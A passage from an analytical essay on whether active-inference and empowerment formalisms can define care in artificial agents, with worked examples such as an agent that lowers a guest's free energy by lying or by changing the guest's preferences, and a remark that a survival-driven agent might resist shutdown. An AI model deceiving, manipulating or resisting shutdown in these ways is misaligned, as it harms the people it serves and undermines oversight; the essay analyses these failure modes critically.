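1. An embodied agent is part of its environment, which can damage its senses, its limbs and the system that chooses its actions.
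2. It can also die, in the sense of entering a state from which no action leads anywhere else, and it drifts towards such states unless it works to avoid them.
3. It therefore needs a drive to keep itself going.
4. Over a long and unpredictable future, the best way to keep going is to keep many options open.
5. Other agents can increase or reduce those options, and cooperation often makes more futures reachable for everyone.
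6. Protecting others' ability to act is therefore useful to the agent.
7. The boundary of the self depends on what the agent can reliably predict and coordinate with, so dependable partners can become part of the self it looks after.

They express "keeping options open" as empowerment, which *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) describes as the mutual information between an agent's actions and future states, at its maximum:

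E = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is the resulting state, and the maximum is over ways of choosing actions. An agent that can reliably reach any of four rooms has an empowerment of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A dead agent has zero empowerment because it can't influence the resulting state.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks because, although death has zero empowerment, more empowerment does not always mean a better chance of survival. A climber on a ridge may have more routes open than someone in a mountain hut and still be in more danger. Christov-Moore and colleagues say only that empowerment and survival go together on average. They also limit the fifth step to settings where agents depend on one another enough, and acknowledge that agents may restrict each other when they see empowerment as a contest.

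The step from usefulness to care is the most doubtful. Suppose a partner can unlock doors that give the agent eight rooms instead of four, raising its empowerment from 1.39 to 2.08 nats. The partner then falls ill and can't open doors, so the agent is back to four rooms. Nursing the partner would confine it to two, with an empowerment of 0.69 nats. If the partner might recover, nursing can still increase the agent's expected empowerment over time. Nursing lowers empowerment by 0.69 nats while it lasts, and recovery raises it by the same amount in every later period of the same length. With ten such periods to come, a chance of recovery above one in ten is enough. If the partner will certainly never recover, the agent leaves, because nursing would only reduce its empowerment, however many periods remain.

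The seventh step is supposed to help here, because the partner may by then be part of the agent's self. However, Christov-Moore and colleagues base membership in that self on coordination, reliability and a shared future, and a permanently disabled partner may have lost all of these. Even full membership would not guarantee protection, since an agent can sacrifice part of itself to survive, as a lizard does when it sheds its tail to escape a predator.

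A better defence would be that agents form lasting attachments. Evolution may have favoured parental love because it helped parents to pass on their genes, but parents don't stop loving a child who will never have children. An artificial agent might likewise learn to protect its partners because this usually benefits the agent, and keep doing so when it doesn't. Its care would then come from the attachment, but the argument from empowerment includes nothing that would stop the agent from dropping the attachment after recalculating its benefits.

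Christov-Moore and colleagues outline how researchers could build such agents but don't simulate any. They leave open whether maximising empowerment leads to care for others, and acknowledge that an agent with a drive to survive might resist being shut down. They think that powerful agents with no stake in the world could be even more dangerous.

### Freedom for a pet

They do cite one simulated case of apparent altruism, from research on the maximum occupancy principle. According to *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), an agent can behave purposefully without any external reward if it tries to make its future actions and states as varied as possible. Such an agent avoids death because a dead agent has no variety ahead of it. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the quantity that it maximises, which can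 be written as

V = E[Σ γᵗ(αH(A | s_t) + βH(S′ | s_t, a_t))]

The two H terms are the entropies of the agent's actions and of the states that follow. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts. Here γ is the discount factor for the future, not the precision.

In the simulation, the agent shares its environment with a pet, and the pet's state is part of S′. Christov-Moore and colleagues report that the agent gives up some of its own freedom of action so the pet can move more, although nobody gave it the goal of helping. The formula shows why this can happen. A pet shut in one square adds no entropy, but a pet that can wander at random among four squares through an open door adds 1.39 nats at each step. With equal weights, this gain is larger than the agent's loss if keeping the door open takes away a choice between two equally likely actions, which is worth 0.69 nats.

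The pet's movement counts directly, whether or not it helps the agent, so this case is a better candidate for care than the partner with the keys. But the agent values variety in the pet's movement, not the pet's welfare. A pet running about in terror would score as well as one at play, and a sleeping pet would add nothing, so the agent would have a reason to wake it. And the pet counts only because the modellers included its state in the agent's description of the world.

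### When a group has a model of its own

The free energy principle suggests another way for the self to grow. If a group has a Markov blanket, researchers can describe the group itself as an agent. Waade and colleagues point out that modellers write the individuals' generative models but have to infer the group's.

Waade and colleagues tested a way of doing this with a simulated slot machine that has three levers. One lever gives the usually preferred outcome with probability 0.8, and the other two give it with probability 0.2. A simple program passes each result to a group of 4, 8, 16 or 100 active inference agents, which vote for a lever. Another program then pulls a lever at random, with each lever's probability equal to its share of the vote. They treated the whole arrangement as one participant in an experiment and estimated its action precision, which is how reliably it chooses the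 lever it rates best.

| Members | How the group chooses | Estimated precision of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | In proportion to votes | Same as the members' |
| Differing in precision | In proportion to votes | Close to the members' average, but rising more slowly |
| Differing in precision | Majority always wins | Much higher, especially in large groups |
| Differing in what they want | In proportion to votes | Much lower |

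The behaviour of a group whose members want different things therefore looks like that of a single indecisive agent, even if each member knows exactly what it wants.

The experiments did not combine conflicting preferences with majority rule, but the result is easy to work out. Suppose 60 members want the outcome that the best lever usually gives, 40 want the other outcome, and all vote reliably. The group will look decisive because it pulls the same lever every time, but the 40 will get what they want in only a fifth of the rounds.

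Waade and colleagues placed the group's members inside a predefined Markov blanket, so the experiments do not show how a group becomes an agent. They also note that a group may lack a suitable model of its environment, and that different models can produce the same behaviour. Finding a model that fits a group's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the group has its own aims, and even weaker evidence that it cares about its members.

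### A flock and a predator

Maisto and colleagues simulated a flock of 100 birds, each on its own square of a grid. As the birds align with their neighbours, a Markov blanket forms by itself around many of them and marks the group's boundary. Some birds act as the flock's sensory states and others as its active states, while those inside the blanket all face the same way.

In a flocking simulation, a predator appears briefly at step 5, before the birds have formed much of a flock, and again at step 35. Birds that sense it become stressed and turn in random directions, and their stress spreads to their neighbours. Maisto and colleagues ran the simulation 500 times and excluded 32 runs in which the first alarm had not died down before the second. The birds' alignment broke down sooner after the second appearance, even though stress spread by the same rule both times.

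They also measured how much the birds' states revealed about which quarter of the grid the predator was in. A single bird's state revealed almost nothing, but the states of two birds together could reveal more. For example, each bird might be equally likely to face any direction wherever the predator was, while the chance that both faced the same way depended on the predator's position. Across all 4,950 pairs in 1,000 runs, this joint information was significant only for the second predator. For adjacent birds it was significant for both predators, but for birds three or five squares apart it was significant only when the larger flock had formed.

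Maisto and colleagues call this implicit collective knowledge and suggest that it may explain the faster response. The measurement shows that an observer could extract the information from pairs of birds, but not that the flock uses it. The flock responds by breaking up. No bird tries to preserve the flock or protect another bird, and because the simulated predator never catches anything, the flock has no losses to prevent.

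### Whether a group can do well by sacrificing a member

The flock simulation does not report a free energy for the group, so it can't show whether the flock would do better by giving up a bird. In biology, a larger whole sometimes seems to benefit from losing a part. Doctor and colleagues argue that properly connected cells can't injure their neighbours without soon feeling the effects themselves. Yet a human embryo's fingers separate because the cells between them die, and if the embryo's goal is a hand with five fingers, those deaths bring it closer to that goal.

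The answer also depends on how one measures the group's free energy. Waade and colleagues note that the joint free energy of a group is the sum of its members' free energies. If every member gets what it prefers, the group should also behave as if it had got what it prefers. But it is unknown whether this sum equals the free energy under the group's own generative model. That model might include only what the group observes as a whole, such as whether it has found food. It would then not represent a starving member.

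Even minimizing the sum of the members' free energies allows a group to sacrifice one of them. Suppose each of ten members has a free energy of 0.5 nats, for a total of 5. If the group can lower nine of them to 0.1 by raising the tenth to 3, the total falls to 3.9. If the tenth member then dies and drops out of the sum, the total falls to 0.9. The total would also have fallen, from 5 to 4.5, if the tenth member had died without benefiting anyone. Averaging does not solve the problem, because a group can lower its average by losing the members with the highest free energy.

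A modeller could rule this out by keeping a dead member in the sum at a high fixed value, or by capping each member's free energy. Requiring every change to leave nobody worse off, as Ho and colleagues do for two people, would also protect each member, but it would forbid some acts of care, such as a parent going hungry so that a child can eat.

Waade and colleagues suggest giving individuals preferences that include other members' goals. They also propose simulating evolution to test whether selection between groups produces more altruistic members than selection between individuals. Neither experiment would need to treat the group as a self, because the altruism would be in the members' own preferences. A member could give something up because it wanted the others to do well. The group's total might fall by just as much if the others forced the member to make the same sacrifice.

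## Lowering another's free energy without helping them

A group can lower its total free energy by abandoning one of its members. One person's free energy can also fall without any improvement in that person's life, so an agent that uses free energy as a guide to helping someone may lower it without helping them.

Suppose the agent in the warm room has a guest who prefers warmth with probability 0.9. The heater is off, so the guest predicts warmth with probability 0.2. The guest's score, which is the divergence between what the guest predicts and what the guest prefers, is 1.36 nats. The agent ignores its own comfort (λ = 1) and does whatever lowers that score most. It can therefore change the room, the guest's prediction or the guest's preference to lower the score.

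| What the agent does | Actual chance of warmth | Chance the guest predicts | Guest's preference for warmth | Guest's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.36 |
| Runs a heater that works nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Falsely persuades the guest that warmth is likely | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Brings the guest to prefer cold | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Only the heater warms the room. If electricity costs the agent anything and talking is free, the agent will talk.

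A lie about the temperature will probably not last, because the guest can feel the air. If the guest gave warmth a probability of 0.9 and then finds the room cold, their surprise is 2.30 nats. It would be 0.22 nats if they had given cold a probability of 0.8. An agent that looks ahead would take this later surprise into account. But foresight discourages only lies that people can check, and someone who is told that their lost savings are safe may believe it for years.

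A change of preference is more stable, because nothing the guest observes later will contradict it. Even if the agent only makes the guest indifferent between warm and cold, the score still falls from 1.36 to 0.19 nats.

### Why the unreliable heater wins

As before, a heater that never fails does slightly worse on this score (0.105 nats) than one that fails one time in ten. The agent would therefore choose the less reliable heater for the guest, who would be cold one evening in ten.

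Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, trace this kind of behaviour to using a divergence. They think it may explain probability matching, in which people offered one option that pays off 90 per cent of the time and another that pays off 10 per cent often choose the worse one about a tenth of the time. Someone who does this at a slot machine loses a little of their own money, but an agent that chose another person's medicine this way would sometimes deliberately pick the worse drug.

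The agent could instead score plans by expected value alone. The faultless heater then has an expected loss of 0.105 nats and the unreliable one 0.33, so the agent picks the faultless one. The two rules agree when preferences are sharply peaked.

However, scoring by expected value alone removes the information-gain term. According to *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), agents that follow such a rule learn as little as possible on the way to their goals and keep their environment regular and predictable. An agent that arranged someone else's life this way would make it very dull. It could still cheat by convincing the guest that the room was certain to be warm, which would improve the score from 1.86 to 0.105 nats.

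### The dark-room problem

Critics of the free energy principle have long asked why, if organisms minimise surprise, they don't find a dark, silent room and stay there. *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Thornton, Friston and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a 2026 review of the textbook of that name, answers a recent version of the objection from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith.

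Hunger does not obviously solve the dark room problem, because hunger that is predicted is not surprising. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) cites the philosopher Colin Klein's point that a person lying in the dark could predict that they will get hungrier and then die.

The standard reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as its surroundings. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) argues that most agents would be highly surprised to be shut in a dark room, because they have innate or learned prior beliefs about the states they should be in. *Controlled Optimism* (2020), by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, calls these optimistic predictions. Someone in a famine still predicts adequate blood sugar, and looks for food because the prediction keeps failing.

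Another reply, from Seth, Millidge and colleagues in *Curious Inferences* (2020), is that an agent that minimises free energy over a long period must reduce its uncertainty about the world, so it will leave the room to learn even if this brings more surprises at first. The information-gain term in the formula for expected free energy represents this curiosity.

These replies concern an agent acting for itself. Friston, the physicist in the 2012 conversation, says that an agent can reduce surprise by changing its sensory input, its predictions or its model. These correspond closely to the heater, the lie and the change of taste. He adds that a dark room is unsurprising only to an agent that evolution or development has fitted to live in one, such as a cave animal. An organism normally can't choose what it is fitted for, so it has to treat its deepest preferences as given. Another agent may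 be able to choose for it, as when a parent brings up a child.

People's preferences can be influenced. Van de Cruys and colleagues point out that people adopt goals from parents and peers, and that a hunger striker's social or ideological expectations can temporarily outweigh bodily ones. They use this flexibility to explain human motivation, but it also means that an agent trying to lower someone's free energy by changing what they want would often find preferences it could influence.

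*The Problems with Prediction* (2017) splits the dark-room problem into three concerns: whether the theory has empirical content, which surroundings it predicts an organism will seek, and whether it can explain exploration. The last two raise new difficulties when one agent chooses for another.

### Someone who expects misery

The guest expects a cold room but wants a warm one. Finding it cold gives the guest a surprise of 0.22 nats, and finding it warm gives 1.61. An agent that minimised the guest's variational free energy would therefore leave the heater off. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) makes the general point that the location of the minimum depends on whether the modeller assumes preferences. Without them, free energy is lowest when the agent's model fits the world well, as a pessimist's model already does in a bad situation.

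With expected free energy and a separate preference prior, the cold room scores 1.36 nats and the agent switches the heater on. The reply from prior preferences therefore covers this case as long as the model keeps the guest's preferences separate from their expectations. If a model treats preferences as a kind of expectation, the reply works only if the prior beliefs reflect how good the outcomes are, which is the condition Moutoussis and colleagues state for active inference to seek good outcomes. Someone who has learned from experience to expect misery, deep down and confidently, may not meet this condition.

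Sun and Firestone's *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) describes a person who predicts that they will drink too much on a night out and asks their friends to keep an eye on them. The friends would have a reason to encourage the drinking whether they minimised their own prediction error or the drinker's, and in the second case they would think they were doing the drinker a favour.

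Giving up hope can also lower a person's free energy. Van de Cruys and colleagues mention a child who sees herself as a maths whiz, finds that she isn't that good at it, and revises her expectations. The mismatch between her expectations and her performance shrinks, just as it would if she got better at maths. A tutor who wanted only to shrink that mismatch could teach her or, more quickly, discourage her.

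### Confinement to a predictable life

Sun and Firestone also imagine a "Homeostatic Room", with a drip that supplies the right nutrients and a thermostat that keeps the temperature ideal. The room meets every bodily expectation, yet they doubt that anyone would stay. They accept that a person might leave if they also optimistically predicted seeing friends and going on hikes.

When people decide for themselves, wishes like these affect what they do even if nobody has listed them. An agent that decides for someone else works from its own model of them, so whatever the model omits has no effect on the decision. Suppose a care-home resident would like to go out on seven days in ten. If the agent's model includes outings, locking the door raises the resident's score to −ln 0.3 = 1.20 nats. If the model includes only food, warmth and medication, locking the door doesn't raise the score, and may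 even lower it by preventing falls.

So the standard reply protects the resident only if the agent knows what the resident wants. It gives even less protection to someone raised to expect only an indoor life, who might find the outside world alarming. *Learned uncertainty* (2022), a paper on anxiety, holds that too much uncertainty conflicts with a system's goal of staying in its characteristic states, and by that standard opening the door would harm this person.

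### Someone who wants novelty

Information gain gives the agent a reason to let another person explore, if it counts that person's gain as well as its own. The term can be essential for an artificial agent that prefers transitions its world model can predict with certainty, such as the one described in *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024). Under the usual rule, that agent would pick the actions from which it expected to learn least, so the design adds a scaling parameter that sets how strongly it favors information gain.

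But the amount a person learns does not capture everything they want from a new experience. Suppose a reader of a detective novel thinks four suspects are equally likely to be guilty. Finding out who did it provides ln 4, or 1.39, nats of information, whether the reader learns it on the last page or a friend reveals it on the first. A friend who cared only about how much the reader learns about the murderer's identity would therefore have no reason to keep quiet.

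Sun and Firestone raise the case of a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip. The argument from long-term prediction error cannot easily explain this choice, because the patient has little future in which to use what they learn. The formula explains it better than the argument behind it does, since it assigns value to information whether or not that information is ever useful. The formula is less able to explain why someone wants to hear a favourite song again, and would need an explicit preference for the song. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail.

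People can also enjoy things they never thought to want. In *Cultivating creativity*, Constant, Friston and Clark (2024) observe that a predictive agent can escape a dark room only if it already believes that it should. They simulated agents travelling from the centre of a large grid to its edge and collecting rewards on the way. In an unchanging world, 99 per cent of the agents moved in one direction throughout, and agents collected 2.98 rewards on average. When the researchers scattered the rewards differently on every trial, the agents moved in much more varied ways but collected only 2.43. Disrupting the agents' beliefs as well produced the most variety and the fewest rewards, 2.18.

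Each of these agents acted alone, and the researchers caused the disruption. A caretaker that considered only the rewards of the agent in its care would have kept the world unchanged.

### Someone who wants a hard truth

Information gain measures how far a belief moves, not whether it moves towards the truth, so it doesn't protect people from lies. Suppose a treatment has failed, but the patient thinks there is a one in five chance it worked and will believe whatever the doctor says. The truth would raise the patient's probability that it failed from 0.8 to 1, a gain of 0.22 nats. A lie would raise their probability that it worked from 0.2 to 1, a gain of 1.61 nats.

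The lie also gives the patient better news. If the patient's preferred probability for good news is 0.9, the truth scores 2.30 − 0.22 = 2.08 nats and the lie scores 0.11 − 1.61 = −1.50 nats, where lower is better. Including the patient's information gain in the score makes lying more attractive.

The problem doesn't arise when an agent plans for itself, because it averages over the observations it expects. It cannot expect to learn anything from a message it knows to be false. But a doctor choosing what to tell a patient can pick the message that will change the patient's beliefs the most, even if that message is false.

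Most people who ask for a diagnosis want to know the truth about their health, not just to be comforted. A preference prior over observations cannot encode that wish, because the patient observes the same thing whether the good news is true or a convincing lie.

### Scoring real outcomes against present preferences

One repair is to use the agent's own prediction of what will happen, and to compare it with what the guest wanted before the agent did anything:

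G = D[q_agent(s | π) ‖ C_now(s)]

Here s is the room's actual temperature. If the formula used thermometer readings instead, the agent could tamper with the thermometer. With this formula, running the heater still lowers the score to zero, but lying to the guest or changing the guest's taste now leaves it at 1.36. The modeller could replace the divergence with expected value so that the agent also chooses the faultless heater.

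This rule assumes that the agent predicts the world accurately and knows what the guest wants. The robot with mistaken compassion in Okada and Yanagisawa's corridor was wrong about this, though it still helped in some cases. The rule also assumes that present preferences are worth satisfying, which is doubtful for someone who has learned to accept misery, and it gives the agent no reason to introduce anyone to music they have never imagined.

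The agent also can't keep using the old preferences forever. If the guest comes to like cool rooms on their own, a considerate agent should turn the heater down. An agent using the old preference would leave it on, and might even try to stop the guest's taste from changing, since a guest who liked the cold would open the window. The rule therefore needs a way to separate changes the agent caused from changes it didn't, which is hard because people who live together constantly influence each other.

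Albarracin and colleagues have tested a simple version of this repair. Their agent scores its partner's outcomes with a fixed table of payoffs, so the partner's beliefs don't affect the score. They compare their approach with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot is built to share a human's reward function and tries to infer it. Their experiments cannot show whether such a score prevents manipulation, because agents can only cooperate or defect, and neither move lets an agent lie to its partner or change what the partner wants.

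The game also barely distinguishes spite from indifference. Pairs of agents that gave each other's outcomes a negative weight, and so valued each other's losses, defected together in 100 per cent of rounds, while purely selfish pairs did so in 99.9 per cent. The game is therefore unlikely to reveal subtler faults in an agent's concern for its partner.

Albarracin and colleagues warn that an agent with low empathy could use an accurate model of another's preferences to manipulate them. But in the warm room, the agent that lies to its guest has the maximum empathy setting, λ = 1.

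### Leaving beliefs and preferences alone

A modeller could instead forbid the agent from changing the guest's beliefs or preferences. But an agent can rarely change someone's surroundings without also affecting their beliefs. The heater works partly by changing what the guest expects, and the guest may draw conclusions from seeing the agent switch it on. The ban would therefore have to cover only actions whose benefit comes from the change in belief or preference itself.

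Even then it would forbid too much. Telling someone the truth is an attempt to change their beliefs, and parents who teach a child to share are trying to change what the child wants. Beliefs can also be part of medical treatment. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite evidence that confident expectations of pain relief affect responses as far down as the spinal cord, so a doctor who never tried to change a patient's expectations would sometimes leave them in more pain.

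A softer rule would penalise the agent for making the guest's beliefs less accurate. Suppose we add a penalty to the guest's original score, equal to the divergence between the actual chances and the chances the guest predicts. Persuading the guest that warmth has a probability of 0.9 then gives a total of 1.36 nats, no better than doing nothing. But persuading the guest that the probability is 0.6 lowers the total to 0.65, so the agent still misleads the guest, though by less.

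A heavier penalty makes the best lie smaller but never removes it, because a very slight exaggeration adds almost nothing to the penalty while still reducing the mismatch between what the guest predicts and what the guest wants. A similar penalty on changing preferences would likewise permit slight changes to what the guest wants. The agent stops having a reason to lie only when the guest's beliefs no longer count towards the score, as in the formula that uses the agent's own predictions.

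The Prisoner's Dilemma experiments did not test such bans, because the agents had no forbidden action to avoid. A test would need at least one more option, such as sending the partner a message that might be false.

### Counting the other's information gain

The last repair keeps the other person's information gain in the sum, so the agent has a reason to let them explore and to answer their questions. The usual definition of information gain fails in the doctor example, but the agent could instead measure how much closer the patient's belief moves to the truth. Honest news would still be worth 0.22 nats, and a lie that left the patient certain of something false would carry an infinite penalty.

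This version assumes that the agent knows the truth, or at least has a better estimate of it than the other person. An agent that was confidently mistaken would see itself as correcting everyone else. The version also assumes that people want to know the truth. Many do not want to be told the end of a novel, and some decline a genetic test for an untreatable disease. A scaling parameter like the one in FEPS, set separately for each person and subject, could allow for this if the agent could find out the right value.

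The weight would sometimes have to be large. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) shows that minimising expected free energy amounts to maximising information gain only under special conditions, which include outcomes that follow with certainty from the plan. Otherwise the agent trades information gain against other things. An honest answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most 0.69 nats of information on average, while the patient's preference for good news over bad is 2.20 nats. An agent forbidden to lie might therefore say nothing, even to a patient who had asked for the truth.

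The information bonus in Albarracin and colleagues' model rewards an agent only for what it learns itself, and they have not yet isolated the bonus's effect on behaviour. Their results therefore do not show whether an agent with this bonus would tell its partner an unwelcome truth.

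## Whether the formalism defines care or restates it

The weight an agent gives to its partner's outcomes when choosing is a better candidate for defining care than a fall in the partner's free energy, which cannot define care because the agent can cause it by lying. But the idea of giving weight to others' interests is much older than active inference, and calling the weight λ could make the idea more precise or merely give it a symbol.

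### Four tests

An operational definition ties a concept to something that people can set or measure, as a thermometer does for temperature. For care, such a definition would have to meet four conditions:

1. It names a quantity that researchers can set in a program or measure in a living thing.
2. The quantity can change while the agent's predictions about its partner stay the same.
3. Each value of the quantity rules out some behaviour, so an observation could show that the value is wrong.
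4. Researchers can find the quantity in an agent that nobody built to have it.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. A programmer who sets λ = 0.6 already knows how much weight the agent gives its partner, but researchers didn't set this weight in the rats that learned to free their trapped companions, so they can't know it in the same way.

| Mechanism | Set or measured | Separate from prediction | Rules out some treatment of the partner | Found where nobody put it |
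|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shared protentions | Not yet | No | No | No |
| Added preferences | Yes | Yes | Only if the partner can change | Not yet |
| λ | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the payoffs are known | Not yet |
| Coupled drives | Yes | Yes | Yes, if both agents' needs are known | No |
| Enlarged self | In part | In part | No | No |

An agent that models its partner accurately can help, ignore or exploit it. Shared protentions have no measure yet, and Albarracin and colleagues grant that their proposal is not a specific testable model. An agent with added preferences can behave exactly like a selfish agent with milder tastes until its partner leaves or changes. Coupled drives meet the first three conditions, but the agents Yoshida and Man trained without coupling never learned to help.

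Defining care through an enlarged self works less well. One version measures the size of an agent's goals, but a demon who obstructs everyone can have goals as large as those of someone who helps everyone. Another includes partners in the self partly because the agent can predict them, which again ties concern to prediction.

### Measuring λ

λ is easy to set but harder to measure. It describes only the balance between self and partner. Albarracin and colleagues considered giving the agent two separate positive weights, one for each player, and showed that this adds nothing except a change in precision. An agent with weights of 2 and 3 and a precision of 1 makes the same choices as one with λ = 0.6 and a precision of 5. An agent that cares intensely about both players therefore looks like one that cares mildly about both but chooses more consistently.

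An observer also needs to know the payoffs to tell from the players' moves how much they care about each other. In one comparison, pairs with λ = 0.3 and the usual payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) cooperated in 78 per cent of rounds, and so did pairs with λ = 0.5 and milder payoffs (4, 3, 2 and 1). The rates match because cooperating with a partner who is going to defect has the same weighted advantage in both games. The agent loses 1 point in either game, while the partner gains 4 points in the first and 2 in the second. Weighting the partner's gain by λ and the agent's loss by 1 − λ gives 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 in the first game and 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the second.

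The agents themselves face a similar problem when they estimate each other's λ. In their model of a partner, the probability that it cooperates is

P = σ(β(α + ρf + 5λ − p − 1))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β is the partner's precision. α is a plain inclination to cooperate, ρf is the reaction to the other player's earlier move, and p is how likely the partner thinks the other player is to cooperate. Because α and λ enter only through the sum α + 5λ, a partner with α = 1 and λ = 0.1 behaves exactly like one with α = 0 and λ = 0.3. The agent cannot tell an inclination to cooperate (α) from concern (λ), however many rounds they play, except through its starting assumptions.

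The simulations show signs of this. An agent that faced a partner with λ = 0.7 inferred a strong inclination to cooperate, although the partner's decision rule contained none. A second game with the milder payoffs would help separate α from λ, because 5λ − p − 1 becomes 3λ − 1 and the two parameters enter through a different sum, α + 3λ. If α stays the same across games, that sum is 1.3 for the partner with α = 1 and λ = 0.1, but 0.9 for the one with α = 0 and λ = 0.3. The two partners behave alike in the first game, but the one with the habit would cooperate more in the second. Levine used people's choices in economic experiments to estimate a similar weight, which suggests that λ could meet the fourth condition, but nobody appears to have done this with the active inference model.

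Researchers could also look for λ by letting it develop. Albarracin and colleagues suggest that it could adjust within an interaction, form slowly over an agent's lifetime, or evolve over generations, with differences in payoff driving selection. But in their game, selection would usually work against concern, because a selfish agent earns more than an agent with λ = 0.6 against either type of opponent. Against a λ = 0.6 agent, the selfish agent earns about 5 points a round, while another λ = 0.6 agent earns about 3. Against a selfish agent, it earns about 1, while a λ = 0.6 agent earns nothing.

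Concern could still spread if similar agents tended to meet. Suppose each agent meets its own kind with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. A few empathic agents in a selfish population earn about 3r each, while the selfish agents earn about 1, so empathy spreads if r is above one third. Once empathic agents are common, they earn about 3 and a selfish newcomer earns about 5 − 4r, so they keep newcomers out only if r is above one half.

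### Altruism as a preference prior

The simplest argument for restatement is that a modeller can turn any ordinary utility function u into a preference prior:

C(o) = exp(βu(o)) / Z

Here β sets how sharp the preferences are, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since ln C(o) equals βu(o) minus a constant, the prior ranks outcomes as the utility function does.

Suppose Ana has one meal. She values eating it at 1 and seeing a hungry friend eat it at 2. With β = 1, her prior gives probability 0.27 to eating the meal and 0.73 to giving it away. If she disliked her friend and valued seeing the friend eat at −2, the probabilities would be 0.95 and 0.05. Both versions of Ana minimise expected free energy, so that description does not distinguish a kind person from a spiteful one.

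Samuel Gershman, in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, calls this kind of planning "a notational variant of Bayesian decision theory", provided that the preferred probabilities match the utilities. Gershman also asks why they should match. Someone born into poverty may find it highly probable that they will go without basic goods, but this does not make it desirable. The usual answer is that evolution has made organisms treat bad states as improbable, because ancestors who spent much time in them had fewer descendants. The theory could make distinctive predictions where probability and utility differ, but modellers usually stipulate that the two match.

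Someone has to supply the aims in either framework. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) notes that one approach needs a utility function and the other needs a reference function. Requiring such a function doesn't determine how much weight an agent should give to a friend's meal.

### Where the translation is imperfect

Writing a utility function as a prior can change the agent's choices, because expected free energy includes more than expected value. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, examined the claim that active inference contains expected utility theory as a special case. When agents can observe everything relevant, active inference matches a version of expected utility theory that limits how much information the agent can process. Otherwise, the two scores differ by the ambiguity term.

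The ambiguity term can affect whom an agent helps. Suppose an agent can visit one of two friends, and either visit would do the same amount of good. It can read one friend's mood correctly 99 times in 100 and the other's 80 times in 100. Ambiguity is 0.06 nats for the first visit and 0.50 for the second, so the agent favours the friend who is easier to read. An agent that weighed only the good it could do would have no preference. This difference doesn't obviously improve the account of care.

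Kuhn also describes a paraglider choosing between two mountains. The paraglider has a 0.6 chance of reaching the top of a 1 km mountain and a 0.4 chance of reaching the top of a 1.5 km one. A paraglider who fails ends up in a chasm and gets a reward of zero. An active inference agent whose prior comes directly from the heights is indifferent, because both plans have the same expected reward and the same entropy. An economist can describe a cautious person by scoring each outcome as, for example, the square root of the height. The lower mountain then has an expected score of 0.6 and the higher one 0.49.

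A modeller could put the same square root into the preference prior, which would make the active inference agent cautious too. Kuhn thinks personal utility functions fit awkwardly with a theory that claims to start from physics. The same issue arises if Ana has two meals to give and thinks a friend's second meal matters less than the first. Active inference can represent her view only after someone has found out what it is.

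According to *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), the standard active inference method is guaranteed to maximise reward only one step ahead, even with very sharp preferences, exact inference and a known environment. Longer plans, like an altruist's plan to fetch food and then deliver it, require a recursive method such as sophisticated inference.

In one of the formulations that Champion and colleagues studied, preferences over observations must also be compatible with the way states produce observations. Suppose a friend is either happy or unhappy, and smiles 90 per cent of the time when happy and less often when unhappy. Whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the two states, a smile cannot be more than 90 per cent likely, so an agent in that formulation could not have a preferred probability of 0.95 for seeing one.

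These exceptions narrow the case for restatement, but a modeller can still reproduce most altruistic choices by selecting a suitable prior and planning method. The modeller can also explain the same choices without altruism. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) relates the free energy principle to the complete class theorem, a result in statistics which implies that for any behaviour and any preferences, some prior beliefs make the behaviour optimal. If a gift costs the giver 1 and a grateful friend would return 3, a selfish giver who puts the chance of repayment above one third will make the gift. An observer needs separate evidence about the giver's beliefs to tell this giver from an altruist.

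### Control as inference

Like active inference, control as inference treats choosing an action as a problem of inference. It was developed within reinforcement learning, and its model contains an extra variable that records whether the agent acted optimally. The probability of "optimal" is exp(r), where r is the reward, shifted if necessary so that it is never positive. The agent assumes that its future actions will be optimal and infers which actions would make that likely.

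Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, compared the two methods term by term. Active inference puts goals into the prior over observations, whereas control as inference puts them into a likelihood, the probability of being optimal given a state and an action. They also built a version of active inference that puts goals into the likelihood, and in a fully observed environment it has the same objective as control as inference. Standard active inference adds information gain, which directs exploration towards what the agent does not know, while control as inference explores by varying its actions at random.

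In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a one-step control-as-inference agent can make the same choices as the empathic agent with its information bonus switched off. Its reward is the weighted payoff, (1 − λ) times its own plus λ times its partner's, multiplied by the precision of 4, and it selects actions with a softmax of the expected reward. At λ = 0.3, for example, both agents cooperate 88 per cent of the time with a partner that is certain to defect. The control-as-inference agent has the same concern for its partner as the empathic agent, but it has no preference prior and no expected free energy.

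*Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) likewise derives an equivalent of active inference from optimal control. Such results make it hard to argue that active inference has discovered what care is. λ is still meaningful, since a quantity that appears in several frameworks may be worth measuring in any of them.

### The falsifiability dispute

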